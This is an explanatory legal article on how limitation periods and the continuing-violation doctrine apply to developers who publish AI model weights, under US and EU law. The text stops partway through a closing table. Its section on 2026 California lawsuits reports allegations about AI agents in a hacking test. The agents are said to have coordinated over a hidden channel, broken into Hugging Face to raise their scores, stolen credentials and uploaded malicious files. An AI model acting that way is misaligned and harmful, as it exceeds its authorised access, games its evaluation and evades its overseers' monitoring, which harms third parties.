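# Continuing-violation doctrine and developer liability for released AI model weights

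## How released model weights differ from a hosted model

A company that trains an AI model can keep it on its own machines, or a contractor's, and let people use it over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. This is a hosted model. The company can also publish the model's weights, the file that makes it work, so that anyone can download and run a copy. An open-weight model can do harm years after publication, through a copy that its developer has never seen and cannot change.

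The law has long dealt with acts that cause harm long afterwards, such as selling a machine with a hidden fault or burying toxic waste. Because the time to sue is limited, whether a claim is allowed can depend on when the wrong happened. The continuing-violation doctrine lets a court treat conduct that lasts for years as a single ongoing wrong, so that it is not too late to sue over the early part. For released weights, the issue is whether the developer's duty ends on publication, continues afterwards, or begins again with each copy. The answer depends mostly on state law in the United States, much of it made by judges, and mostly on legislation in the European Union.

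### Weights and their copies

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly small amount of code that tells a computer how to combine them with the user's text. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Developers arrive at them by training, which is slow and very expensive, but copying the trained weights is quick and inexpensive.

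Developers that publish a model's weights often withhold the training data and some of the code, so outsiders can run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. An open-weight model is therefore not necessarily open-source. The weights matter most for legal purposes because anyone who has them has a working model.

Developers usually publish model weights by uploading the files to a hosting site, most often Hugging Face, with a licence and a description called a model card. Each download is a complete and separate copy. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), one benefit of local copies is that the user always has the same version and depends on nobody else for it. But a copy with a dangerous error will also keep making that error until somebody replaces the file.

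The hardware needed to run a copy varies widely. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At its original 16 bits per weight, it needs at least 810 gigabytes of memory and eleven high-end graphics chips. At 8 bits per weight, it needs 405 gigabytes and eight chips, which together cost about $200,000 when the paper was written. A company, a university or a well-funded criminal could afford that. But a model with 8 billion weights, which DeepSeek made by training a small model to imitate its large one, runs on a personal computer.

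The most common way to compress a model is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Another is pruning, which deletes some of the weights. People also change what a model does by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples, such as medical notes or legal contracts. Some fine-tuning methods need far less computing power than the original training did. People can also merge two models by combining their weights. They then upload the result, often under a new name, and others download it and modify it further.

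*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who builds on whose models, counts a model as derived from another if its maker took the other model's weights and trained, quantized or merged them. Sharing a design or some code is not enough. By this definition, a small model trained only to imitate a larger one's answers is not derived from it, even if it has learned the same mistakes.

Families of derivative models can be large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, describes a family tree of 146 derivatives descended from a single IBM model. But model ancestry is poorly documented. Hugging Face held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing where models come from. Uploaders can choose whether to name a parent model, and nobody verifies what they enter. More than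 60% of models have no documented parent.

That gap matters to an injured person who has to show which developer's model the harmful one was built from. Technical tests may help, since at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 found traces of a model's ancestry in its weights that survive fine-tuning, merging and compression. These tests can also be wrong. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as a worse failure than a missed match, and a court would have reason to do the same.

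### What the developer can do after launch

When someone types a question into a hosted model, the text goes to the developer's machines, the model runs there, and the answer comes back. Other companies' software can send requests the same way through an application programming interface (API). Because every request passes through systems the developer controls, the developer keeps certain powers after launch. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists these as updating safety filters, revoking access, monitoring use and shutting the system down, and observes that the developer loses all of them when it publishes the weights.

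| Power | Hosted model | Copy that someone has already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The developer can record requests and answers | The developer sees nothing |
| Correct | One change reaches every user | A new version reaches only those who choose to fetch it |
| Restrict | The developer can block accounts, cap use and filter answers | Only the licence terms remain |
| Shut down | The developer can switch the model off | The developer can delete its own download page |

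Licence terms are a weak substitute. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway, which Özcan and colleagues cite as evidence that such clauses can enforce little. Safeguards built into a model are also unreliable after release. Users can deliberately remove them by fine-tuning, and research that Özcan and colleagues review shows that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident, with changes that standard tests do not catch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise states that after a release the risks spread irreversibly across borders and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

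After releasing a model's weights, the developer can still warn people, publish a corrected version, take down its own page, and ask sites that carry copies to take them down, but copies in private hands will remain. A model can also be both hosted and released. Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's v3 were each sold through a paid API while their weights were free to download, so the same model could be corrected for API users but not for people running their own copies. When a third company runs an open-weight model as a service, that company, the deployer, can log and block use and switch the service off, but the developer cannot.

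Control of a hosted model has its own drawbacks. Solaiman and colleagues mention surveillance, leaks of sensitive inputs, and models that change without notice to the businesses relying on them. These are reasons people want the weights.

### Some legal vocabulary

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can give the victim a remedy. Negligence is the commonest tort, and it consists in failing to take reasonable care. The injured person, as plaintiff, must establish several things against the defendant:

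- Duty: the law required the defendant to take care to protect people in the plaintiff's position.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is close enough for the law to count. A stranger's later act can strain that link.
- Harm of a kind the law compensates, such as bodily injury.

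Product liability law covers injuries from defective products. A product may be defective because of a manufacturing error, an unsafe design, or the lack of an adequate warning. In some of these cases the maker is liable even if it took all reasonable care, which gives plaintiffs a reason to argue that a thing is a "product".

The usual remedy is damages, meaning money for harm that has occurred. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something in the future. A judge can enforce an injunction only against someone able to comply.

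American writing on this subject relies on the Restatements, which summarize judge-made law in particular fields. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, has produced them since shortly after its creation in 1923. According to the institute's *Frequently asked questions*, Restatements are addressed primarily to courts and give the law as it stands or as a court might appropriately state it. The latter leaves room for a view about where the law should go. Restatements are not statutes, and *Restatements*, a Gonzaga University School of Law library guide for students, does not class them as primary authority, though it notes that courts usually give them more weight than other commentary. A Restatement rule on warnings after a sale, for example, becomes law in a state when that state's courts adopt it, and some have declined to do so.

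### The California suits of 2026

Two cases from autumn 2026 illustrate litigation over models that the developer still runs. Both concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own instead of only answering questions.

On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers during a test of their hacking ability. LASST alleges that OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers, or automatic filters, that normally stop high-risk cyber activity. Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports LASST's further allegations that about 1,200 agents communicated over a hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack, looking for data that would raise their scores. The agents also stole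 credentials and uploaded malicious files, according to allegations reported in ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI calls the incident serious and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices, and on the state's anti-hacking statute. It seeks an injunction, not damages. The order would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST also invokes AB 316, a recent California law that stops companies from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm on its own.

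On 12 November four other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court, again under the Unfair Competition Law. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the plaintiffs list further incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also say OpenAI took days to discover the July attack.

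The plaintiffs complain that the companies cannot control how their models behave, but the companies do control whether the models run. OpenAI can restore its filters or cancel a test, and all five companies can decline to launch their next model. A defendant could therefore obey the order, regardless of the merits of the case.

A court has no similar way to control published weights. Meta and OpenAI have released open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss-120b, and an order against new models would not affect the copies already downloaded. Even an order covering the existing models could bind only the company, not the thousands of people who hold copies and are not parties to the case.

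### Release, copying and injury

With a hosted model, the developer's conduct and the user's injury usually happen close together in time, because the developer's own machines produce a dangerous answer when the user receives it. With open weights, the developer's act is the release, which has a specific date. Other people, mostly strangers, then copy the weights many times, some from each other without ever visiting the developer's page. An injury may follow the next day or ten years later, and the injured person may not know whose model gave the answer.

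To test the rules, suppose a company publishes the weights of a model, M, on 1 March 2027. It charges nothing but publishes them for commercial advantage. On 1 September 2027 it learns that M recommends dangerous drug doses. On 1 October 2027 it deletes its download page and publishes a corrected version. Copies of the original remain elsewhere, and three people later come to harm.

| | Date of injury | Source of the harm | Time since M's release |
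|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | June 2028 | An unmodified copy of M | 1 year 3 months |
| Ben | May 2032 | A derivative of M that another firm released in January 2030 | 5 years 2 months |
| Carla | April 2037 | An unmodified copy of M | 10 years 1 month |

The date of copying is unknown for Ana and Carla. Either may have encountered a file downloaded while the company's page was still up, or a copy of a copy made long after the company deleted the page. Ben's case involves a second release, by a firm that had the weights of M and could have tested them for the fault. By the time of that release, the company had known of the danger for more than two years.

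If M had been a hosted model, the 1 October 2027 correction would have reached every user at once, and no other firm would have had the weights needed to build Ben's version.

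## Which laws reach a model that is given away

M's developer gave M away, and most people who downloaded it dealt with the company only by accepting its licence. Much of the law on dangerous goods developed around sales, so the developer's natural first defence is that this law does not cover gifts. If a court agreed, it would not need to decide how long the developer's duties last.

The defence is weak against a negligence claim. Against stricter forms of liability, its strength depends mostly on why the developer gave the model away.

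### Whether software is a product in American law

American courts have not settled whether software is a "product", and so whether product liability applies to it. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) collects recent rulings on both sides. In *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), a Missouri appeals court held that a ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023, a federal judge in California held that certain design features of social media platforms are products. The same year, a California state judge hearing similar cases ruled that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue.

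The first major ruling on a chatbot built on a large language model came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued after her teenage son, a user of the company's Character.AI chatbots, killed himself. A federal trial court in Florida let her product liability claims proceed. It treated the chatbot as a product to the extent that her claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions in it.

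*Garcia* has limited value as precedent because it is a trial court's ruling on a motion to dismiss. Such a ruling does not bind other courts, and at that stage the judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Character.AI also ran its chatbots itself, so the court did not need to consider whether publishing weights counts as distributing a product.

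The product liability label may matter less than the litigation suggests. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability, though often called strict, comes close to negligence when the complaint is a missing warning or a design whose risks outweigh its benefits. The label helps a plaintiff more in a state that tests whether the product was as safe as consumers expect, because that test depends less on the maker's conduct. Product liability also reaches more defendants, since it covers every business in the chain of distribution.

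### Gifts with a business purpose

Even if a model is a product, American product liability applies only to those in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products. Under the Restatement on product liability, some giveaways are commercial, including those that promote the giver's other commercial activities.

Ramakrishnan applies this to open weights with a hypothetical case. A developer publishes a model without properly testing whether it encourages self-harm, and a teenager downloads a copy and comes to harm. If the developer published the weights for commercial advantage, Ramakrishnan thinks it "arguable (if not entirely clear)" that product liability applies. One such advantage is selling more of a product that people use with the free model, a strategy called commoditizing the complement. If the developer had no commercial motive, the release was "almost certainly not" a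 commercial distribution, and the plaintiff has to rely on negligence.

Courts could apply product liability to every release, but Ramakrishnan objects that this would catch too many people. For example, a hobbyist who downloaded a defective model and put it into a free app would be liable, as a link in the chain of distribution, along with the company that trained the model. Judges could make exceptions, but each one would make the law harder to predict.

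Negligence law covers conduct that creates a risk of harm, whether or not anything is sold, and publishing weights is conduct. A court can still decline to impose a duty of care on policy grounds, and developers would presumably ask it to, citing the public benefits of open models. Ramakrishnan would let plaintiffs reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model's behaviour closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect. If courts adopted this idea, being confined to negligence would disadvantage a plaintiff much less.

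Proof is a bigger obstacle, because victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to show which downloaded model the criminal used. A hosted model's logs would make this easier. The causation requirement therefore favors publishing weights, the riskier way to release a model. Negligence law partly offsets this, because a jury may find that publishing the weights without adequate reason was itself careless.

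### The comparison with charities

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that generosity should not affect liability at all. Critics of open models have mostly disputed whether the models are really "open source". Choi thinks this concedes too much, because it assumes that a model that was really open source would be immune from liability. He traces the assumption to charitable immunity, an old rule that shielded hospitals, churches and other charities from negligence suits. Most American states abandoned the rule during the twentieth century, so charities are now generally liable for injuries they cause by carelessness. Choi sees no reason to treat donated code or models differently.

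Choi's earlier article, *Tainted Source Code* (2025), compares donated code with contaminated food and blood. At common law, giving food away did not excuse the giver from liability. Legislatures later gave food donors limited protection, which suggests that any protection for open models should come from a statute with conditions.

This argument is persuasive about negligence, and it fits Ramakrishnan's account. It is a weaker reason to apply product liability to free releases, because the commercial requirement there has a separate purpose. That requirement limits a stricter rule to businesses, which can usually spread the cost of injuries across their customers, and it excludes others besides charities. The comparison with charity is also generous to the largest developers, since a company that publishes weights to strengthen its other products would have had a weak claim to charitable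 immunity even when that rule was in force.

### The European directive

In the EU, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines "product" to include software and makes manufacturers liable even if they were not at fault. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the court presumes it once the claimant shows that it is likely, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

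The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breach of privacy on their own. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, but the directive does not let a contract limit what an injured person can recover.

The EU directive does not mention model weights. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, name AI systems as software and treat their providers as manufacturers. They also say that information is not a product, and give e-books and "mere source code" as examples. A developer could argue that a weights file is only data, which does nothing until someone runs it. The argument is probably weak, because the recitals describe the danger of software as the damage it can do when it runs, and people download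 weights to run them.

#### When it starts, and where

The directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It repealed the 1985 directive from 9 December but kept the old rules for products placed on the market before that date, so neither directive covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the new directive to cover products placed on the market after 8 December, and the EU published the correction in May 2026. Models released earlier, such as Llama 3.1, stay under the 1985 directive unless a later download counts as a new placing on the market. Lawyers disputed whether the 1985 directive covered software.

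The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the law was published on 27 October. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, Austria had only a ministry's draft as of 4 December, and consultation on it had closed on 12 November. Member states have little freedom to depart from the directive, so a late law should closely resemble the others. Until a state's law is in force, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. National courts can only interpret their existing law in line with the directive, as far as the wording allows.

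#### The open-source exclusion

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside the course of a commercial activity. Charging nothing is not enough to qualify for this exemption, because the directive expressly covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business.

The directive covers only products that someone supplies commercially, so a model's licence matters little. Even a model with the most permissive licence is covered if its release is commercial, and a restrictive licence does not bring a model released with no commercial purpose within the directive.

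The directive does not define "commercial activity", and its recitals support arguments on both sides. Uploading software to an open repository does not by itself count as commercial, and supply by a non-profit normally does not either. Supplying software for a price counts, as does supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security or compatibility. A company that gives weights away to attract customers asks for neither money nor personal data. But the recitals also cover free products supplied in a sponsoring campaign, because such supply still has a business character, and a strategic release of weights looks much like one. Januschewsky, who builds software, thinks a free tool on a company's own website probably counts as commercial.

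When a business builds non-commercial open-source software into its own product, the business is liable for defects in that software and the original author is not. If a university publishes a model for research and a firm puts it into a paid symptom checker, a patient injured by the model's error can claim under the directive from the firm but not from the university. If the model's developer had released it commercially, the patient could claim the full amount from either.

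Choi argues in a 2025 article that it is impractical to make the companies that use open-source code bear the whole burden of checking it, because software companies do not work that way. The directive nonetheless places that burden on them when the code is non-commercial. It leaves other national liability rules intact, so the patient could still sue the university for fault.

Fault claims against AI developers are hard to prove. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make them easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps. By late October, lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

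### Two regulations with their own exemptions

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation of 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices. According to the European Commission, it covers open-source software only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A company that builds open-source software into a commercial product must meet the requirements for the whole product. The act also sets lighter duties for "stewards", organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but are not its manufacturer.

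The act partly clarifies what "commercial" means, though courts need not interpret the directive the same way. Under its recital 18, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 18*, authorities should ignore how a developer financed the software. A developer could use this to argue that being a profit-making company does not make its releases commercial. For many AI companies, however, the Commission's guidance on the act supports treating releases as commercial. According to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*, the guidance treats selling paid editions, or using the software to make money from services, as commercial activity.

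The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, regulates a general-purpose model from the time the developer first makes it available in the EU, which includes uploading the weights to a public repository. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an open licence removes the duties to keep technical documentation for regulators, to give documentation to companies that build on the model, and, for developers outside the EU, to appoint a representative there. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

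These exemptions do not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties apply to the most capable open models, where a mistake at release is likely to matter most.

### Whether common licences qualify

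De Gregorio's *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a dilemma in the AI Act's open-source exemption. If "open source" required publishing the training data, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models would all fail to qualify. If open weights were enough, risky models might escape scrutiny. The Commission's later guidelines take a middle position. A developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, but not the training data, and the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model.

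The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences meet that test. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence fails because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and the guidelines list such thresholds as disqualifying. Licences that allow only research or non-commercial use also fail. Narrow safety restrictions are acceptable if they are proportionate and do not single out particular groups.

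The wording of the Cyber Resilience Act and the product liability directive fits weights less well than the AI Act's does. According to Interoperable Europe's comparison, the AI Act's exemption refers to a model's parameters, while the other two laws describe software whose source code is openly shared. A release of weights without the training code might be open source under the AI Act but not under the other two.

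The laws also treat business models differently. Under the AI Act, a developer that publishes weights freely and sells optional services alongside them can keep its exemption. Those services may make the release commercial under liability law. A company could therefore have less paperwork to file with the Commission because its model is open, but still have to fully compensate people the model injures.

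### M under each regime

| Regime | Trigger | Treatment of free release | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence | Careless conduct that risks physical harm | Covered, unless a court makes a policy exception | Covered |
| US product liability | Commercial distribution of a "product" | Arguably covered if it serves a business purpose | Arguable |
| Directive 2024/2853 | Commercial supply in the EU after 8 December 2026 | Covered if commercial, whatever the price or licence | Probably covered |
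| Cyber Resilience Act | Commercial supply of software or connected devices in the EU | Covered if commercial; lighter duties for stewards | Probably covered, but most duties start in December 2027 |
| AI Act | Making a general-purpose model available in the EU | Covered; an open licence removes some duties, unless there is systemic risk | Covered; extent depends on licence and training compute |

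M's developer published the weights for commercial advantage, which undermines its best defence in both Germany and the United States. If Ana took her overdose in Germany in June 2028, she could probably sue under the new law without proving carelessness. In the United States she could sue for negligence, and whether she could also claim product liability would depend on the state.

A harder issue is that M hurt her by giving bad advice. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because its health column contained a dangerous error. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. M's developer would cite that case in Germany. In America, it would cite the distinction in *Garcia* between an app and the ideas in it.

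Ana can reasonably answer that the newspaper printed a fixed text written by a person, whereas M generated its answer when someone ran it, and that the fault lies in how the developer trained and tested the model. The directive's recitals support her, since under them a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

Ben and Carla could make the same argument. Ben might also be able to sue the firm that released the derivative, if that release was also commercial. Carla is injured more than ten years after M's release, so the directive's ordinary ten-year limit may already have ended her claim.

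## When the time to sue starts and ends

Someone injured by a released model can lose a good claim by suing too late, and two kinds of deadline apply. A limitation period usually starts when the claim arises or when the injured person finds out about it. A statute of repose, or in EU law an expiry period, starts with the sale or release, so it can end before the injury happens. The continuing-violation doctrine mainly affects limitation periods. Carla's difficulty is with repose, because ten years have passed since M's release.

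### Accrual and discovery

At common law, a claim accrues when its last element occurs. The Supreme Court of California listed the elements as wrongdoing, harm and causation in *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013). In a case against the developer of an open-weight model, the harm nearly always comes last. M's developer may have been careless when it released the model on 1 March 2027, but Ana's claim did not accrue until her overdose in June 2028. California gives people two years to sue for personal injury, so there she would have until June 2030. Ben's two years would start in May 2032 and Carla's in April 2037.

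Someone first hurt years after a release seldom needs the continuing-violation doctrine, because her claim has only just accrued. The doctrine allows some claims that would otherwise be too old.

Accrual on injury can still be harsh on people who do not know why they are ill. If Ana's overdose damaged her kidneys slowly, she might blame her original illness for years. Most states soften this with the discovery rule, which postpones accrual until the plaintiff discovers the claim or has reason to. Reasonable suspicion is often enough to start the limitations period, and the plaintiff need not know how serious the injury is.

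States differ on whether a plaintiff must also know whom to sue before the time to sue starts. In California, not knowing the defendant's identity generally does not postpone accrual, so a plaintiff sues unnamed defendants and adds the names later. This is awkward for someone who knows a health app gave her a dangerous dose but not which model the app was running, or which older model that model came from.

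Under the doctrine of fraudulent concealment, the time to sue also does not run while the defendant's deception keeps the plaintiff from suing. If M's developer had hidden what it learned on 1 September 2027 and Ana had sued late as a result, she could invoke this doctrine.

### Two doctrines under one name

Courts use the phrase "continuing violation" for two different rules. The California court, citing a law review article by Graham, noted that some lawyers call them the "pure" and "modified" forms of the doctrine.

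The pure form of the continuing-violation doctrine treats many acts as one wrong. The time to sue starts to run only when the conduct stops, and the plaintiff can recover for all of it, including acts that would otherwise be too old. The modified form divides what looks like one long wrong into several claims, each with its own deadline, and the plaintiff can recover only for those still within their deadlines. California courts call this continuous accrual, though separate accrual is a plainer name.

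*Aryeh* shows how much money can depend on the choice. Jamshid Aryeh ran a copy shop and leased two copiers from Canon. He alleged that Canon billed him for at least 5,028 test copies its technicians ran during 17 service visits between February 2002 and November 2004. He sued in January 2008 under California's Unfair Competition Law, which gives plaintiffs four years to sue. The lower courts thought the four years had started with the first improper charge in 2002, so they dismissed the whole case.

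The state supreme court reinstated part of it. The pure form did not help Aryeh, because he could have sued over each overcharge as soon as it happened, and he had been recording them since 2002. But Canon had a duty to leave unfair charges out of every monthly bill, so each bill that included one started a new four-year period to sue. Aryeh could pursue charges from January 2004 onwards, but not earlier ones.

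Courts join acts into one claim because some injuries build up from slights that are not serious enough to sue over individually, and a victim should not have to guess the day they became serious. They let the time limit run separately for each breach because otherwise a defendant who was not sued in time over the first breach could repeat it forever without liability. A defendant who is still breaking the law also has little claim to the protection of a time limit.

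*Aryeh* also settled that the usual accrual rules apply to the Unfair Competition Law, under which the non-profits sued OpenAI and the other AI companies in 2026. Those suits were filed within months of the alleged incidents, so the deadline is unlikely to matter in them. It would matter if a plaintiff used the same law to sue over an old release of weights.

In *Rethinking the Continuing Violation Doctrine*, an article first posted in 2014, Peled argues for narrowing the doctrine because the tests for a continuing tort lack a coherent theory and so give inconsistent results. Under Peled's proposal, courts would never use the doctrine to compensate for past losses, which Peled thinks other rules on time limits handle better. They would use it only to stop a wrong that might otherwise go on indefinitely, mainly by injunction.

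On this view, the doctrine has little to do with copies of M. Until 1 October 2027, a court could have ordered the developer to close its download page. After that date, an injunction would have had nothing to stop, except perhaps the developer's silence about the danger. The proposal would disadvantage other victims, though. A person who has suffered years of abuse knows about each incident as it happens, so the discovery rule does not preserve her claim for the early years.

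### Continuing conduct and continuing effects

Both forms require wrongful conduct that continues or recurs, not just harm that lingers after the conduct has ended. The Illinois Supreme Court illustrated the difference in *Feltmeier v. Feltmeier* (2003) with a city that dug a subway tunnel under someone's land. The owner's claim arose during construction. The tunnel's continued presence was a lasting effect of the digging and did not extend the time to sue.

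In *Feltmeier* itself, the conduct had continued. Lynn Feltmeier alleged that her husband had abused her physically and verbally throughout their 11-year marriage and after it. He argued that a separate two-year limit ran from each incident. The court held that she could sue over the whole period because intentional infliction of emotional distress, the tort she alleged, can consist of a pattern of acts. There was no single day on which the pattern became serious enough to sue over, so the limit ran from the last act.

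The same court had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *Belleville Toyota*. A car dealer complained that Toyota had shortchanged it on vehicle allocations for a decade. Toyota allocated vehicles two to four times a month and made a new decision each time, so the court held that each allocation was a separate violation with its own deadline to sue.

Federal employment law makes a similar distinction. In *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Abner Morgan, an Amtrak electrician who had complained of racial discrimination going back to 1990. He filed his charge in February 1995, and the statute covered acts from the previous 300 days, back to May 1994. The court held that he could not recover for older dismissals, refusals of training or other discrete acts, even if they were related to recent ones. But it treated a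 hostile work environment as a single unlawful practice made up of many incidents, so if one incident fell within the 300 days, a court could consider them all.

A release of weights looks much more like a discrete act than a hostile environment. It happens on a known date and is enough by itself to support a claim once someone is hurt. A developer that carelessly published one model in 2027, another in 2028 and a third in 2029 would have committed three separate wrongs, and under *Morgan* a common policy behind them would not make them a single violation.

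#### The pills

The closest decision on repeated use of a dangerous product concerns Mirapex, a drug for Parkinson's disease that can cause compulsive gambling. Marc Mancini took it from January 2006 to July 2010 and ran up large debts. His doctor had told him of the possible link by April 2008, but he did not sue until 30 December 2010, and California's time limit for suing was two years. His lawyers argued that each of nearly 5,000 doses gave him a new claim, so he could at least recover for the two years before he sued.

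Judge Loken, writing for the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, rejected a continuing-violation argument in *In re Mirapex Products Liability Litigation* (2019). Mancini complained that the manufacturers had failed to warn him, but he could not point to a new wrong by them each time he took a pill. The court treated the failure to warn as a single wrong, and the time to sue started once he had suffered real harm and knew the probable cause. His later losses were only more harm from the same wrong.

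Mancini also argued that the drug had made him legally insane, which would have stopped the limitations period from running. The court pointed out that in 2008 he chaired a college department and earned $57,800 from speaking engagements.

California's own courts have reasoned the same way outside medicine. An article that two property lawyers wrote for the Association of Business Trial Lawyers describes a suit against NBCUniversal over a television series allegedly based on stolen ideas. Each new episode added to the harm but was not a new breach of contract. The article contrasts this with a songwriter's royalties, where each missed payment starts its own deadline to sue.

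#### The pollution cases

Pollution is a closer analogy than pills to the spread of model weights, because pollutants keep moving after the polluter has stopped. In *Taygeta v. Varian* (2002), the highest court in Massachusetts considered solvents that Varian had dumped on its own land until the early 1970s and that groundwater was still carrying onto Taygeta's property. Taygeta sued in May 1996, when the limit was three years, and the trial judge dismissed the nuisance claim because the dumping had ended long before. The high court restored the claim because new contamination was still coming from Varian's land, which made the nuisance a continuing one.

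In 1995 the same court had ruled against landowners whose soil contained gasoline from a neighbour's leaking tank. The neighbour had removed the tank more than six years before the landowners sued, and no more gasoline was entering their land. In *Taygeta* the court also cited a Restatement rule that a person who creates a harmful physical condition can remain liable for it even when no longer able to stop it.

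A plaintiff could use that rule against an AI developer, since copies of a released model also keep spreading after the developer can no longer stop them.

The argument is unlikely to succeed. Private nuisance protects the use of land, but Ana suffered a bodily injury. Varian also still owned the land the solvents were leaking from, whereas new copies of M made after 1 October 2027 come from the computers of strangers who choose to make them.

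Another line of cases would hurt the plaintiff. In California, a trespass is continuing if the defendant can end it and permanent if not. Noise and smells from an airport are continuing. A telephone company's cables, buried ten feet down and meant to stay for a century, were permanent, so the owner's time to sue started when the company laid them. Montana has a similar test. Justice Rice dissented in *Christian v. Atlantic Richfield Co* because, in his view, the majority had left a time limit only on pollution that nobody could reasonably clean up. Nobody can retrieve the copies of M, so by this test its release is a permanent harm. The time to sue starts early, and the developer is exposed to suit for less time than if the harm could be undone.

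### The upload, the open page and the silence

The cases point toward treating a single upload as one act and the copies that remain in circulation as its effects. Someone who runs M in 2037 is like Mancini taking another pill, because the developer does nothing new when the model runs.

The download page is a harder case. M's developer learned of the dangerous doses on 1 September 2027 but left the page up for another 30 days, so everyone who downloaded the file in September got it from a company that knew it was dangerous. A plaintiff would call each of those downloads a new wrong, like each of Canon's bills. The developer would point to the television episodes and argue that it made one decision to publish and that later downloads only added to the consequences.

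The plaintiff has the stronger argument here, because the developer's wrong changed in September from, at most, failing to test M properly to supplying something it knew could kill. But winning this point would not give most victims more time to sue, since their claims accrue only when they are hurt. It would help them more in proving that the developer was careless.

Silence counts as a wrong only if the developer had a duty to speak or act. *Tenth Circuit Clarifies Application of the 'Continuing-Violation' and 'Repeated-Violations' Doctrines* (Holland & Hart, 2023) describes *Wyo-Ben v. Haaland*, a federal appeals case about a long failure to act. A mining company had applied for land patents in 1993, and the Interior Secretary never decided whether its application was exempt from a freeze on processing them. The company sued about 25 years later under a six-year limit. The court let the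 case continue because Congress had re-enacted the exemption every year, which put the Secretary under a continuing duty to decide and made each further failure a new violation.

That reasoning depends on the continuing duty, which in *Wyo-Ben* came from a statute. An AI developer has no comparable general duty to strangers, but American courts sometimes require sellers to warn of dangers they discover later, or require people who have created a lasting risk to take care to reduce it. Even where such a duty exists, under *Mirapex* the time to sue runs from when the plaintiff learned of the danger, because a warning would do nothing for someone who already knows about it.

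### Where the doctrine would change the result

The doctrine matters most when the same model repeatedly hurts one person. Suppose a man with chronic pain runs his own copy of M and follows its dosing advice every week from January 2028. In January 2030 his doctor tells him that the doses are damaging his liver. He keeps following the advice and sues the developer in January 2034, in a state with a two-year limit.

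| Rule | Harm he can claim for |
|---|---|
| One wrong, time runs from discovery (*Mirapex*) | None; his time ended in January 2032 |
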